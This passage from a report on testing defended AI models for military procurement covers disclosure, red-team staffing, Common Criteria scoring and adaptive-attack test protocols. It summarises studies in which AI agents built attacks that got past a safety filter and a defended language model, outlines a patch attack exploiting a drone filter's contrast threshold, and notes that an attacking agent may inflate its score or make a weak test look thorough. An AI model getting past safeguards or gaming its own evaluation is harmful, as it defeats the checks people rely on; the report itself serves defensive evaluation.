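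Most of these assessments examine how the models themselves behave, so they are only indirect evidence about attacks on defenses. METR's stress test of OpenAI's monitoring, which Mowshowitz also mentions, is closer to an adaptive attack. The arrangements show that companies can share sensitive material with outsiders, but they don't show that six weeks on site is enough to break an unfamiliar defense.

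### Trade secrets

A vendor may have spent most of its money on the weights and training methods that testers want to see, and the best testers may also work for its competitors. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI were worried that evaluators inside their offices could take secrets to rivals. Remedies under discussion included having employees observe the evaluators and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once.

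On-site testing addresses much of this objection because the weights never leave the vendor's building. But the vendor's observers can learn which attacks are coming, and the vendor could then patch the product against those attacks alone. The vendor should therefore freeze the product before testing starts, and the observers should not report to the team that built the defense. Barring testers from working for competitors could also make recruitment harder, since few people may have the right skills.

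Another option is escrow, in which the vendor deposits the weights and code with a neutral third party that releases them under agreed conditions. Many escrow agreements cover only events such as the vendor's bankruptcy, so this one must list acceptance testing as a reason for release. The tester also needs to confirm that the deposit matches the product, for example by comparing cryptographic hashes, which are short fingerprints that change if anything in a file changes.

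### Leaks that help real attackers

An enemy would want to steal a full disclosure package, particularly once it includes working attacks. Many defenses fail once attackers know their design, so a leak during testing could leave a system already in use open to attack.

A secure enclave reduces the risk of the weights leaking. Here that means an isolated computer on which testers can run their own code against the model but can't copy the weights out. Staff check whatever leaves the machine. Testers need enough computing power there and the freedom to modify the model, because some checks, such as planting an adversarial example, require retraining its last layer.

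A more restrictive version lets the tester submit an input and receive only a gradient. This is enough for ordinary PGD, but it doesn't keep the weights completely secret. In the simplest case, a linear classifier, the score for class *i* and its gradient are

$$z_i = w_i^{\top}x+b_i, \qquad \nabla_x z_i = w_i$$

In a linear model, the gradient of a class score with respect to the input is the list of weights for that class, so ten requests reveal all the weights of a ten-class model except the constants *b<sub>i</sub>*. A deep network is much harder to reconstruct, but the vendor should still treat a large collection of gradients as sensitive.

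### Models that the vendor can't open

Some vendors build their product around another company's model and reach it over the internet. They can disclose their own filters and instructions but not the model's weights, and they may not know when the supplier changes the model.

The vendor should settle this with its supplier before bidding. The supplier could let government testers work at its site, as OpenAI does with its assessors, and agree to keep one version of the model unchanged during the test. The 2026 manual partly covers this problem by calling for similar testing support when a contractor outsources work. Alternatively, the vendor can use an open-weight model. Testers can then examine the whole model, but so can an enemy, so secrecy can protect only the parts the vendor has added.

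If the vendor or supplier still refuses access, the government can test the product with the access it has and make a weaker claim. The report could state, for example, that no attack succeeded within 50,000 queries by testers who did not know the design. That result is useful if real attackers will have no better access, but it doesn't show that the product would resist attacks after a leak.

The buyer can also refuse to credit a protection that testers couldn't examine. Suppose a model has 35 percent robust accuracy under a full-access attack with its filter off, and 80 percent under a query-only attack with the filter on but sealed. A cautious buyer would plan on no more than 35 percent until the vendor lets testers examine the filter. This gives the vendor a commercial reason to disclose more, since a competitor that allows full testing can support a stronger claim.

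## Who can build the attacks

A buyer who has the vendor's weights, code and thresholds still needs people who can use them to build an attack. The Department of War's 2026 manual on cyber testing warns planners about "low-supply but high-demand" test teams, and people who can break an unfamiliar AI defense are probably even scarcer.

### The skills

Building these attacks mainly takes skill in machine-learning optimization. The attacker has to choose an objective that fits the defense, notice when the search has stalled and work out why. The attacker also has to read research code, because a defense's description may not match what its code does. Somebody on the team must know the sensor and the mission, or the attack may succeed only where it doesn't matter, as with patches that hid stop signs only from cars too far away to need to brake.

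Physical tests also require skills in engineering, such as printing a patch whose colors survive sunlight, and in electronic warfare, such as interfering with satellite positioning. DARPA plans to draw on military operators, government bodies, research centers, national laboratories and industry for the SABER red team, because no single group has all these skills.

Knowing how a defense works isn't enough if the attacker tries only one idea. *RATION* (2026), which proposes an access-control defense for AI agents, tested a single prompt that the defense's developers wrote by hand to defeat it. The prompt succeeded less often than the benchmark's stock attack. Two other attacks could adapt after failed attempts, over up to 200 runs per task.

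### How much work an attack takes

Attack studies rarely report working hours, but a small team can attack several defenses in one project. Three researchers attacked the nine ICLR defenses in 2018, and four attacked thirteen defenses in 2020. But these researchers were some of the most experienced attackers in the field, and most of their targets were small image classifiers with public code.

Getting a defense's code to run can take hours before any attack begins. For *AutoAdvExBench*, a 2025 benchmark of attacks on image defenses, Carlini and colleagues selected 211 papers with public code and tried to run each defense. Most didn't work after a few hours, usually because of outdated software libraries or missing instructions, and 46 papers remained. A contract can spare testers this work by requiring a running copy of the defense with instructions for rebuilding it.

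Physical attacks take far more work, as the size of Kitware's $4 million SABER contract suggests.

Some buyers will also have very little time. The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy requires it to adopt leading models within 30 days of release, according to *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026). Testers working to that deadline would need their tools, staff and access ready before a model is released.

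### Comparing the candidates

| Candidate | Skill | Independence | Clearance | Cost to the buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's own team | Knows the defense best | None | Often in place | Low, or part of the price |
| Service test agencies | Strong on missions and field trials, often weaker on machine learning | High | Yes | Staff time and test ranges |
| Certified cyber red teams | Strong on networks, uncertain on AI models | High | Yes | Staff time, with competition for slots |
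| Federally funded research centers | Often strong in both research and defense | High | Yes | High |
| Universities | Strong record of published attacks | Usually high | Often missing | Moderate |
| Private firms | Varies widely | Depends on their other clients | Some | High |
| Open contests | Broad but unpredictable | High | Rare | Prizes and organization |

*These are general judgments, and individual teams will differ.*

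The vendor's engineers should help the testers but not choose the attacks, since so many developers have overestimated their own defenses.

Academics have published many of the best attacks, but they have little career reason to spend months on one military product. Carlini and colleagues explain that researchers don't usually regard breaking a single defense as a contribution, so published studies tend to break many at once. Foreign students and staff may also be unable to get security clearance.

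Federally funded research centers are nonprofit laboratories that work mainly for the government. They can handle classified material and have no competing product to sell, so they are a good source of attackers if they have the right specialists. A private firm can be just as good, but it may want future work from the vendor whose model it is testing, so the buyer should pay the firm directly and ask about its other clients.

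Contests suit language-model guardrails best, because participants can attack them just by typing. They work poorly for a secret sensor, because the organizers can't show it to most of the people who might break it. The 2026 manual includes bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding flaws, among its test types and allows for classified bounties.

For most systems, a sensible team would have a service test agency in charge, machine-learning specialists from a research center or firm, and the vendor's engineers on call.

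### Independence and qualification rules

The 2026 manual requires test teams to be independent of the system's development and to meet the department's qualification rules for cyber staff and, where required, for red teams. However, its glossary allows the responsible team to include people from the developer, so the test plan should bar anyone who built the defense from choosing the attacks or deciding when to stop. The manual also provides for AI experts in the group that plans the tests, but only "as appropriate".

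The Department of Defense's *DoD Cyber Red Teams* (2024) sets the red-team rules. The National Security Agency (NSA) certifies each team, and US Cyber Command accredits it. Certification covers a team's ability to imitate cyber adversaries and to work on defense networks with minimal risk. A team could meet both requirements without knowing how to attack a neural network. But the NSA also sets standards for outsiders who join a certified team, so a certified team can bring in machine-learning specialists.

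Many adaptive tests may not need a certified team. The 2026 manual waives that requirement on closed-loop test ranges, which are cut off from live networks. Most digital attacks need only a copy of the model on an isolated computer, so the waiver probably covers them. If so, the buyer can choose attackers for their skill with models.

The Department of Defense's *DoD Cybersecurity Activities Performed for Cloud Service Offerings* (2025) requires every cloud contract to include independent cyber testing by a certified and accredited red team. A buyer of a cloud-hosted language model may therefore need that team to test the service and a second group to test the guardrails.

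In March 2025, DARPA told prospective SABER contractors that no defense organization had proper guidelines to certify, accredit and employ AI red teams, and that the department had no testing ground for them and no adequate tools for field work. The 2026 manual includes poisoned training data and model theft among the threats planners should consider, but it still relies on the 2024 red-team rules. The certification gap seems to remain, as no separate certification for AI red teams appears to be public.

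Congress has ordered a review of how the department secures AI, including gaps and the resources needed to close them. The review was due by August 31, 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*, but its findings don't appear to be public either.

### Staffing in the test offices

In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cuts at the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which oversees the military's operational tests. The order reduced the office to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader, about half its previous size.

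Public evidence doesn't show how the cuts have affected AI testing. The effect on acceptance tests is probably indirect, because the office mainly oversees a later stage. But under the 2024 red-team rules, the office also arranges red teams for cyber assessments and helps prioritize requests. With fewer people doing that work, programs may wait longer for a team.

Demand for testing has grown. Kane and Chaudhry report that in May 2026 the department went from one approved supplier of leading AI models on its most highly classified networks to eight, without a matching increase in evaluation staff or infrastructure. A presidential memorandum that June made assurance a priority but did not assign the work to an office or direct money to it.

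Testers also have little experience with AI. *Safe and Effective* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, contrasts AI with crewed aircraft, for which testers have built up institutional knowledge. It recommends sharing case studies, simulation tools and models of the threat. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* proposes that the department's AI office move from vendor-led evaluation to government-led testing, including red-teaming before deployment. That office became the Super Intelligence Office in November 2026, according to Soldier Systems' *Department of War Redesignates CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026).

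Training may eventually help. *Pentagon elevates AI as a 'fundamental requirement' for cybersecurity staff training* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon now treats AI as a basic part of training for its cybersecurity staff. However, people with general AI training are still a long way from being able to diagnose a masked gradient.

### Programs and agents that build attacks

Because skilled people are scarce, researchers have tried to automate the work. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, by Yao and colleagues in 2021, treated an attack as a set of interchangeable parts, such as a loss, a search method and a way around a step with no gradient. Their program searched for the combination that worked best against each defense. It could find combinations that a person had missed, but only among parts that people had supplied.

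Language-model agents can write new parts. *AutoAdvExBench* gave agents the code of 51 real defenses and counted a defense as broken if its accuracy fell below half the normal level. Carlini and colleagues split the job into four steps. The best agent on these defenses, which used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, got this far:

| Step | Defenses completed, out of 51 |
|---|---|
| Run the defense in a usable form | 31 |
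| Make it possible to compute a gradient | 22 |
| Carry out a one-step attack | 13 |
| Extend it to PGD | 11 |

Many of the failures involved gradient masking. In one case, the agent replaced a step that had no gradient with an invented one that didn't help find adversarial examples. When masking was still present at the last step, the agent never found the right fix. The attempts cost $0.51 to $3.74 per defense, depending on the model.

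The benchmark also included 24 defenses that Google had rewritten as simple exercises for students. An agent using the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of these but only 6 of the 51 real ones. People may also do better on exercises than on real defenses, so a buyer choosing a test team should ask candidates to break a published defense in its original code.

No newer score on the benchmark appears to be public. A perfect score is probably impossible, because a few of the adversarially trained models in the set may really be robust.

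*Claudini* (2026) gave a later agent, Claude Opus 4.6, more than 30 published attack methods for language models and a program that scored new ones. The agent wrote a method, ran it, studied the result and tried again, about 100 times. One target was an OpenAI safety filter. On 40 harmful requests that the agent had not seen, the best published method got past the filter 47.5 percent of the time. The best methods from two separate runs of the agent succeeded 75 and 80 percent of the time.

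The agent also developed methods on three unrelated models, which the researchers then tried on the defended model Meta-SecAlign. The best one succeeded every time, compared with 82 percent for the best earlier automated method. Because it was a general attack not designed for Meta-SecAlign, its success is only indirect evidence that agents can tailor attacks. Both targets also had gradients the attacker could use.

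Most of the agent's progress came from recombining and tuning published methods, and new ideas were rare. The agent did much worse when it started with only one method, even with internet access. An agent may therefore struggle most with a defense unlike any that people have already broken.

### How far agents replace experts

AI agents can already run a fixed list of tests. In *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors*, Eniolade (2026) gave three models a written procedure for auditing medical prediction models, which required them to program four kinds of test from scratch. Two of the three completed all 18 of their runs correctly, at a total cost of $8 for one and $12 for the other. But the procedure specified which tests to run, and one of them was FGSM, a weak single-step attack.

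AI agents now do much of the search for attacks on language-model guardrails that experts used to do by hand. In *APEX* (2026), which proposes a defense for AI agents, GPT-5.4 wrote the attack material and optimized it separately against each defense, using feedback from the target. People still chose the three attack methods, all already published. Google DeepMind's cooperating agents also found successful prompt injections against every model tested in 2026.

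There is much less evidence about unfamiliar image or sensor defenses that mask the gradient. Today's agents would probably do far better than the 2025 ones, but a buyer can't yet assume they would find what an expert would. Physical attacks still need people to make and place the objects.

The main advantage of agents is that, at a few dollars per attempt, a buyer can attack every update of a product, whereas a human team might manage only the first version. The Army is moving in this direction for software in general. *As Project Gatekeeper goes live, Army plans integration with frontier AI models* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the Army's Project Gatekeeper, which speeds up security approval for vendors' products, will soon use leading AI models in its testing. DARPA's long-term aim for SABER is an agent that recommends which attack techniques a red team should use, which is more modest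 than full automation.

If a buyer relies on agents alone, an agent may stop where an expert would have succeeded, and its report can make a weak test look thorough. The agent may also raise its score without improving the attack, which is why *Claudini* allowed people to intervene. Somebody who understands attacks has to read the code, particularly when the defense appears to hold.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) warns that if the same family of models builds, defends and tests a product, its behavior becomes predictable and one flaw can affect every stage. But variety alone is not enough, because weaker attackers can miss what a stronger one finds, as Google DeepMind's tests on Gemini showed. A buyer should use the strongest attacker available and add at least one from another developer.

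Secrecy also limits the choice, because a hosted agent would send the vendor's code to another company. Running the agent on the buyer's own closed network avoids this. One of the two best agents in *Claudini* used the open-weight model Kimi K2.6, but that model comes from a Chinese company, and a military buyer's rules may forbid it.

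## Common Criteria penetration testing as a model

Governments already rely on outside specialists to attack firewalls, operating systems and smart cards before buying them. Much of this work follows Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products (ISO/IEC 15408), and its companion standard on evaluation methods (ISO/IEC 18045). At the higher assurance levels, an evaluator studies the product's design and source code and then devises attacks for that product, much as an adaptive tester must do for a defended model.

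### How an evaluation works

An evaluation involves three parties:

- The vendor writes a security target, which states what part of the product is under evaluation and what security it claims to provide.
- An accredited laboratory examines and attacks the product.
- A certification body, usually part of a government, approves the scope, reviews the laboratory's report and issues the certificate.

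Punit Suketu Patel (2026), a former evaluator at a US laboratory, writes in *SoK: Failure Modes in Common Criteria Product Evaluation* that more than 30 countries recognize these certificates. A certificate covers one version of the product in one configuration, and only what is inside the boundary that the vendor drew in the security target. A product can therefore be certified even though nobody examined its most-used features. The vendor of a defended model could likewise draw the boundary to exclude the input filter, or a model that it rents from another company.

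### Five levels of vulnerability assessment

The Common Criteria requirements closest to adaptive testing are a family called AVA_VAN, which has five levels. The *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022) sets out what the evaluator receives and does at each level.

| Level | What the evaluator receives | How the evaluator looks for weaknesses | Attacker the product must resist |
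|---|---|---|---|
| AVA_VAN.1 | The product, its security target, user guidance and public information | Searches public sources | Basic |
| AVA_VAN.2 | Also the interface specification, design and security architecture | Also searches the vendor's documents | Basic |
| AVA_VAN.3 | Also part of the source code or chip design, and some test results | Follows up areas of concern in the documents and code | Enhanced-Basic |
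| AVA_VAN.4 | All of the source code or chip design | Analyzes all the evidence by a method planned in advance | Moderate |
| AVA_VAN.5 | Same as AVA_VAN.4 | Same as AVA_VAN.4 | High |

Source code therefore becomes necessary at the third level. From that level on, the evaluator must also search conference papers and university research for relevant attacks.

At every level, the evaluator has to devise tests based on an independent search for weaknesses. When the vendor's documents are available, the work goes roughly as follows:

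1. Study the documents, and the code if available, and suggest ways an attacker might defeat each protection.
2. Rank these suspected weaknesses by how likely they are to exist, how hard they would be to exploit and how much control they would give an attacker.
3. Write a test for each one, in enough detail for another evaluator to repeat it.
4. Run the tests, and add new ones if the results suggest them.
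5. If a suspected weakness turns out not to exist, find out whether the analysis was wrong or the vendor's documents were.

The method lists general approaches, such as bypassing a protection, tampering with it or monitoring the product for leaked information. The evaluator is meant to think through each approach, and running a standard test for each would not be enough.

A product can still pass if an attack succeeds but is too hard for the attacker assumed at the level tested. The evaluator reports such an attack as a "residual vulnerability", but the certification body of FMV, the Swedish defense procurement agency, requires this only for attacks one category above that level. A buyer who reads an AVA_VAN.2 report may therefore learn nothing about attacks that require a Moderate attacker.

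### Scoring an attack

The evaluator measures the difficulty of an attack, called its attack potential, by adding up points for five factors. The official table includes these values:

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Time to find and carry out the attack | 0 for up to a day, 1 for a week, 2 for two weeks, 4 for a month, 10 for three months, 19 for more than six |
| Expertise | 0 for a layman, 3 for a proficient person, 6 for an expert, 8 for experts in several fields |
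| Knowledge of the product | 0 if public, 3 if restricted, 7 if sensitive, 11 if critical |
| Opportunity (access to the product) | 0 if unlimited, 1 if easy, 4 if moderate, 10 if difficult |
| Equipment | 0 if standard, 4 if specialized, 7 if custom-made, 9 if several custom-made kinds |

A total of 0 to 9 points is rated Basic, 10 to 13 Enhanced-Basic, 14 to 19 Moderate and 20 to 24 High. A product fails at a given level if any successful attack scores within or below that level's range. At AVA_VAN.5, for example, a product fails if even one successful attack scores 24 points or less.

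The official worked example is a terminal protected by a code of four to six digits. The digits must all be different and can't run in sequence, so if a user picks only four digits, there are 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 = 5,040 codes, minus 14 sequences, or 5,026. The terminal locks after six wrong attempts but resets its count after five minutes, so an attacker can try five codes every five minutes without locking it. Finding the right code takes 2,513 attempts on average, or about 42 hours. The attack scores 1 point for time and 0 for expertise, knowledge and equipment. The official total is 1, although the text describes access as "easy", which should add another point, and the terminal fails at every level with either total.

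The same table can score an attack on a defended model. Suppose experts spend three weeks designing a patch that gets past a drone's patch detector. They use the model's weights, which only certain teams at the vendor can see, and need one drone for less than a day.

| Factor | Original attack | After the weights leak |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 4 | 4 |
| Expertise | 6 | 6 |
| Knowledge | 7 | 0 |
| Opportunity | 1 | 1 |
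| Equipment (an ordinary computer) | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 18 (Moderate) | 11 (Enhanced-Basic) |

The drone would pass AVA_VAN.3 before the leak and fail it afterwards, although nothing about the drone has changed.

This scoring gives the vendor credit for secrecy, which goes against Kerckhoffs' principle. But the evaluator first attacks with full access, then estimates how hard it would be for a real attacker to get the same information. This is a sensible way to handle disputes over access, provided the buyer sees the points for each factor as well as the total. In the example, 7 of the 18 points depend on keeping the weights secret.

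### Smart cards and their attack catalogue

An attacker can buy a smart card and study it for months, so the card needs built-in defenses. Card makers, laboratories and certification bodies maintain a shared guide to rating attacks. Version 2.9 was Common Criteria's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards* (2013). The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, publishes a current version, *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), which has applied since December 16, 2025.

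The guide describes nine families of attack, including cutting into the chip, disturbing it with light or voltage so that it miscalculates, and working out a secret key from its power consumption. Evaluators must consider all nine, but they choose, with the certification body's agreement, which attacks to run, and the guide encourages them to look for new ones. The public version only outlines the attacks, but certification bodies provide more detailed descriptions and can supply scored examples.

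According to slides from the smart-card conference CARDIS (2012), such catalogues make evaluations more consistent. Laboratories accredited in general security testing must also qualify for this type of product and then keep up with new attacks.

Several of the guide's rules address problems that also arise with defended models:

- Evaluators score the work of developing an attack separately from the work of repeating it on another card with a script, then add the two scores.
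- Once an attack is well established, evaluators stop awarding points for the time and expertise that went into inventing it. The certification body decides when this happens.
- An "expert" can invent or adapt attacks, while a "proficient" attacker can only follow available procedures. The rating must reflect how hard the attack would be for somebody outside the laboratory, without its in-house tools.
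- The vendor can supply "open samples", on which the evaluator can bypass some protections. The evaluator estimates the score with and without these samples and normally uses the lower one.

Open samples serve the same purpose as versions of a defended model with protections switched off, though evaluators have to justify each request for an open sample. A catalogue of attacks on AI models could start with the published attacks on defensive distillation, *k*-winners-take-all and patch-masking defenses, and record which weakness each attack exploited. No official body appears to keep such a catalogue or decide when evaluators must know a new attack.

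Even mature testing misses serious flaws. Patel lists three vulnerabilities, ROCA, TPM-Fail and Minerva, that researchers found in products certified at high levels. Researchers also defeated a certified device for entering bank card PINs by making a small hole in its case and attaching a paperclip to an internal line.

### European and US practice

ISO (2022) distinguishes attack-based from specification-based evaluation. European smart card evaluation is largely attack-based and now comes under the EUCC, the EU's certification scheme based on Common Criteria. For AVA_VAN.5, ENISA expects testing after the initial vulnerability analysis to take about three person-months for a new chip and one to three person-months for a product built on an already certified chip.

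The US scheme is the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), which the NSA manages. It stopped accepting evaluations based on general assurance levels in 2013, according to Black Box's *NIAP Certification vs EAL Certification for Security Testing*. Vendors must instead meet a protection profile, a fixed set of requirements for one type of product, with tests for each requirement. Under a rule called exact conformance, the evaluation covers everything in the profile and nothing more. To test encrypted connections, for example, the evaluator offers the device one encryption method at a time and compares the methods the device accepts with those the vendor claimed. The laboratory still does some vulnerability analysis, but it has much less freedom to decide what to test.

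NIAP made this change because high-level evaluations took a lot of time and money, and because it wanted more vendors to take part so that government buyers would have more choice, according to the consultancy Corsec in *NIAP's Targeted Assurance Protection Profiles*. Vendors had also been drawing narrow boundaries around what was evaluated and then advertising the high level they achieved, as Forum Systems' *EAL Certification is Dead* describes. A fixed profile prevents this and makes results easier to repeat. Slides that appear to be from NIAP list 81 product evaluations in fiscal year 2024 and 52 profiles.

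The European approach suits products whose attackers keep inventing new methods. It depends more on the evaluator's skill, so smart-card laboratories need the shared catalogue and special qualification.

A fixed profile for defended models would have much the same strengths and weaknesses as a fixed attack package such as AutoAttack. A military buyer could use a profile to set minimum tests, but would have to replace exact conformance with an open-ended requirement to attack the particular defense.

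### What carries over to defended models

The requirement that testers devise attacks for the specific product is the most useful part to copy, because running only a standard package of attacks does not satisfy it. The required design evidence also carries over, but the standard's requirement for source code would need to cover trained weights explicitly, as would the access clauses in a US military contract.

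Independent evaluation is also useful in AI acceptance testing, but Common Criteria is a flawed model for it. The vendor chooses and pays the laboratory, and economists have long argued that this rewards lenient laboratories. A military buyer can avoid the problem by hiring the testers itself.

The rule that a certificate covers only one version suits AI well, since retraining a model with the same settings can introduce gradient masking. But *Fault Attacks on Secure Embedded Software* (2020) warns that vendors may hesitate to improve the security of a certified product because any change breaks the certification. A buyer who demands a full new evaluation after every update may therefore get fewer improvements.

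Common Criteria evaluators also have trouble documenting an attack that fails. Patel gives the example of a device that rejects a wrong password over an encrypted connection. The recording shows that the connection closed, but not whether the wrong password caused it. A tester who attacks a sealed model has the same difficulty.

### Where the analogy is weaker

Common Criteria works best when a vendor can fix a flaw and the evaluator can check the fix. A programmer can often repair a faulty password check by changing a few lines of code. Adversarial examples are much harder to remove, because retraining a model on the ones a tester found may leave many others and create new ones. Smart cards are a partial precedent for evaluating products that are hard to fix, since nobody can easily change the hardware of a card already in use. ENISA notes that issuers normally replace a generation of cards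 after about three to five years.

The pass mark is a bigger problem. Under Common Criteria, a conventional product fails if one sufficiently easy attack succeeds. Even the best image classifiers on RobustBench's main list in 2021 misclassified about a third of images under attack, so all of these classifiers would fail if that rule applied to each image. A buyer of a defended model has to set an acceptable error rate for a stated kind of attack instead.

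Common Criteria also excludes attacks that depend on a weakness in a cryptographic algorithm itself. The evaluator checks that the product implements the algorithm correctly, while other specialists study whether the algorithm is secure. In a defended model, the weakness usually lies in what the model has learned, and evaluators have no list of approved defenses to rely on as they do for cryptographic algorithms.

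Expertise scores may not stay valid for long either. If an AI agent let a proficient person design the drone patch in a day, the attack would score 0 for time and 3 for expertise, and the total would drop from 18 to 11. If the weights had also leaked, the total would be 4. Smart-card attacks can keep their scores longer because some need equipment that costs over €200,000, such as a high-end focused ion beam for altering a chip's wiring. ENISA classes a high-end graphics card as standard equipment, so many digital attacks on models would score few or no points for equipment. According to the Common Criteria method, its point values have no mathematical proof and may need adjusting for different technologies.

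Time and cost are further obstacles. Patel reports that evaluations routinely take months to years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, while the Pentagon wants to adopt leading AI models within 30 days of release. A European standard, *Fixed-time cybersecurity evaluation methodology for ICT products* (2022), makes costs more predictable by setting the amount of work in advance. But a short fixed period could end before testers of an unfamiliar AI defense find out why their attacks are failing.

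### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

The most direct proposal is ISO/IEC 26160, a project to extend Common Criteria to AI. It began on February 3, 2026, and a working group has prepared a draft. According to ISO, the document will explain how to apply the existing assurance requirements and evaluation steps to AI, and will consider a new class of security requirements for AI functions. This guidance could settle whether evaluators receive trained weights and how they should score attacks on a model. Common Criteria itself is changing more slowly. ISO (2026) published a new edition of Part 1 in May, but the listed changes mostly concern terminology and conformance claims.

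*Agnostic AI Protection Profile in the Era of the EU AI Act*, a talk at the October 2026 Common Criteria conference in Rome, proposed a modular protection profile for many kinds of machine-learning system. It favored vulnerability analysis and traditional penetration testing of AI-specific assets over evaluation that concentrates on exploiting the model itself. Such testing could show whether an intruder can steal or replace a model's weights, but it would probably not show whether a defense masks gradients, so a military buyer would still need to test the model with adaptive attacks.

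The talk builds on CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* (2026), a draft European standard on the cybersecurity of high-risk AI systems. The draft covers adversarial examples and aims to provide objective criteria for deciding whether a protection achieves its purpose. Its public enquiry ran until July 14, 2026, with publication planned for January 2027. The standard supports the EU's AI Act, which exempts purely military systems, so an army that wanted to use the standard would have to write it into the contract.

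## Writing defense-aware attacks into a test protocol

Three US military manuals are relevant to attacks against a defended model, but none contains an explicit instruction for testers to tailor an attack to the defense. A buyer who wants adaptive attacks has to put them in the contract and the test plan.

### What the manuals require

The clearest requirement to test with adversarial examples is in DoD Manual 5000.101, the Department of Defense's 2024 manual on AI. Live fire testing, which measures how well a system survives attack, must include "evasion", which the manual defines broadly enough to cover fooling a detector or bypassing a filter. But a tester could arguably meet this requirement with a stored set of attack images. The manual also excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning until test methods for them mature.

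DoW Manual 5000.103, the Department of War's 2026 manual on cyber testing, covers acceptance and applies to all kinds of AI. Its AI checklist names data poisoning and model extraction (copying a model by querying it), but it doesn't name evasion, which is covered only by the phrase "other attacks".

The 2026 manual does allow an optional vulnerability assessment, in which testers study the design and source code and then try to get around the defenses. Test plans must state how freely the team may explore the system and adapt during the test. Even if testers know the system will fail, they may not leave out a component, change a plan or skip a planned test for that reason. They can recommend returning a product for any vulnerability they consider risky enough.

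For live fire procedures, the 2024 AI manual refers testers to the Department of Defense's *Realistic Full Spectrum Survivability and Lethality Testing* (2024), which distinguishes two kinds of test. In a cooperative test, testers work openly and try to defeat the system's security features under agreed conditions. In an adversarial test, a team imitates an enemy while a military unit carries out its mission. Adaptive attacks fit easily into cooperative tests, but the AI manual doesn't require them.

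Two guidebooks from 2025 offer nonbinding advice. The Department of Defense's guidebook on AI-enabled systems warns that standard statistical test designs, which sample a range of conditions and interpolate between them, make a model look more predictable than it is. To find the worst cases, it suggests red-teaming and automated searches in which each result determines the next test. Such a search adapts to the model's outputs, but a tester can run it without knowing how the defense works.

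The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) acknowledges that there are few proven techniques for testing how autonomous systems diagnose and counter adversarial attacks. It recommends including these attacks in test cases and having red teams attack the system after acceptance, though by then the government already owns the product.

Outside the US, the UK Ministry of Defence issued JSP 936, a directive on dependable AI, in 2024. NATO's revised AI strategy, also from 2024, calls for a shared approach to testing across the alliance but does not set out a test procedure.

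### Stating the claim

The protocol below uses an invented example, a drone that finds vehicles from the air. An input filter blurs regions of unusually high contrast, which might be adversarial patches, before the image reaches the detector.

The vendor first states in writing what the defense protects against and how it works. The buyer turns this into a requirement:

> When one patch up to one meter square is on or beside a vehicle, the System shall miss no more than 10 percent of the vehicles it finds without the patch. This limit applies to any pattern on the patch, including one designed with full knowledge of the System.

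Without the second sentence, the vendor could argue that a tailored patch falls outside the contract.

The contract also needs limits on ordinary errors. The guidebook on AI-enabled systems describes a chemical agent detector whose maker earns incentives only for catching attacks. Training under those incentives tends to raise the false alarm rate, possibly until the detector is useless. In the drone example, the system must find at least 90 percent of vehicles without patches and falsely report no more than one vehicle per 100 images.

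A vendor may object that "any pattern" makes the scope open-ended and impossible to price. The clause limits the number, size and position of patches, and the test plan limits the testers' time. But the buyer can't list the attacks in advance, because the vendor could then tune the filter to the list. The vendor therefore carries a risk it can't fully calculate, and will probably charge for it.

### Setting the pass mark

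The buyer collects 600 scenes in which the system finds the vehicle when there is no patch. Testers use half of them to build attacks and keep the other half sealed until an attack is ready for scoring, because a patch may work unusually well on the scenes used to design it. The 2024 AI manual already requires an independent test dataset that developers never receive.

If an attack succeeds at a rate *p* on each independent trial, the chance of no successes in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this to 5 percent gives the highest rate that is still consistent with the result at 95 percent confidence:

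$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

If a patch never hides a vehicle in 300 scenes, the buyer can be 95 percent confident that the patch's true success rate is at most about 1 percent.

The drone's limit is 10 percent, so it can pass with some misses. At a true rate of 10 percent, the testers would expect 30 misses in 300 scenes and see 21 or fewer a little under 5 percent of the time. The pass mark is therefore 21 misses, and the contract should state it. A system that misses 5 percent of vehicles under a given attack would pass about 95 percent of the time, but one that misses 7 percent would pass only slightly more than half the time, so the vendor needs to aim well below the limit.

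These figures assume independent scenes. Suppose the 300 images are frames from ten videos, and a patch either works throughout a video or not at all. The test then has only ten independent trials, and even if no attack succeeds, the true rate could be as high as 26 percent. Each scene should come from a different place or flight.

The calculation also applies only to the attack the testers ran. Running AutoAttack on a million images, for example, would have given a very precise but equally misleading figure for *k*-winners-take-all.

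A buyer would have to treat each team as one trial to make any statistical claim about attacks that nobody has invented yet. If three independent teams all fail, the same formula with *n* = 3 shows that up to 63 percent of comparable teams could still succeed. Lowering that bound to 5 percent would take 59 teams, all failing, and even then the enemy's team might be better than any of them.

### Screening with fixed attacks

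In the first week, the testers run stored patches, a standard patch attack designed against the detector without its filter, and a random pattern as a control. In the example, the best fixed attack hides 180 of 300 vehicles from the unfiltered detector but only 12 from the complete system. The random pattern hides 5. The product moves to the next phase but gets no other credit for this result.

A product that fails screening can go back to the vendor before the buyer has spent much. However, testers who then cancel the later phases may break the 2026 manual's rule against skipping planned tests. The plan can probably avoid this by requiring a product to pass screening before the next phase starts.

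### Building the adaptive attacks

The vendor first freezes the product. In the cooperative phase, two specialists then have full access to it for 30 working days, on the disclosure terms already described. This amount of work is close to what ENISA expects for a new smart-card chip.

The specialists start by writing down what the filter relies on and how it might fail. Their first patch, designed with ordinary gradients, hides 14 of the 300 vehicles in the scenes set aside for building attacks. When they apply BPDA to the filter's all-or-nothing decision to blur a region, the number rises to 58. They then find in the code that the filter ignores any region whose contrast is below a fixed value, so they design a low-contrast patch, which hides 96.

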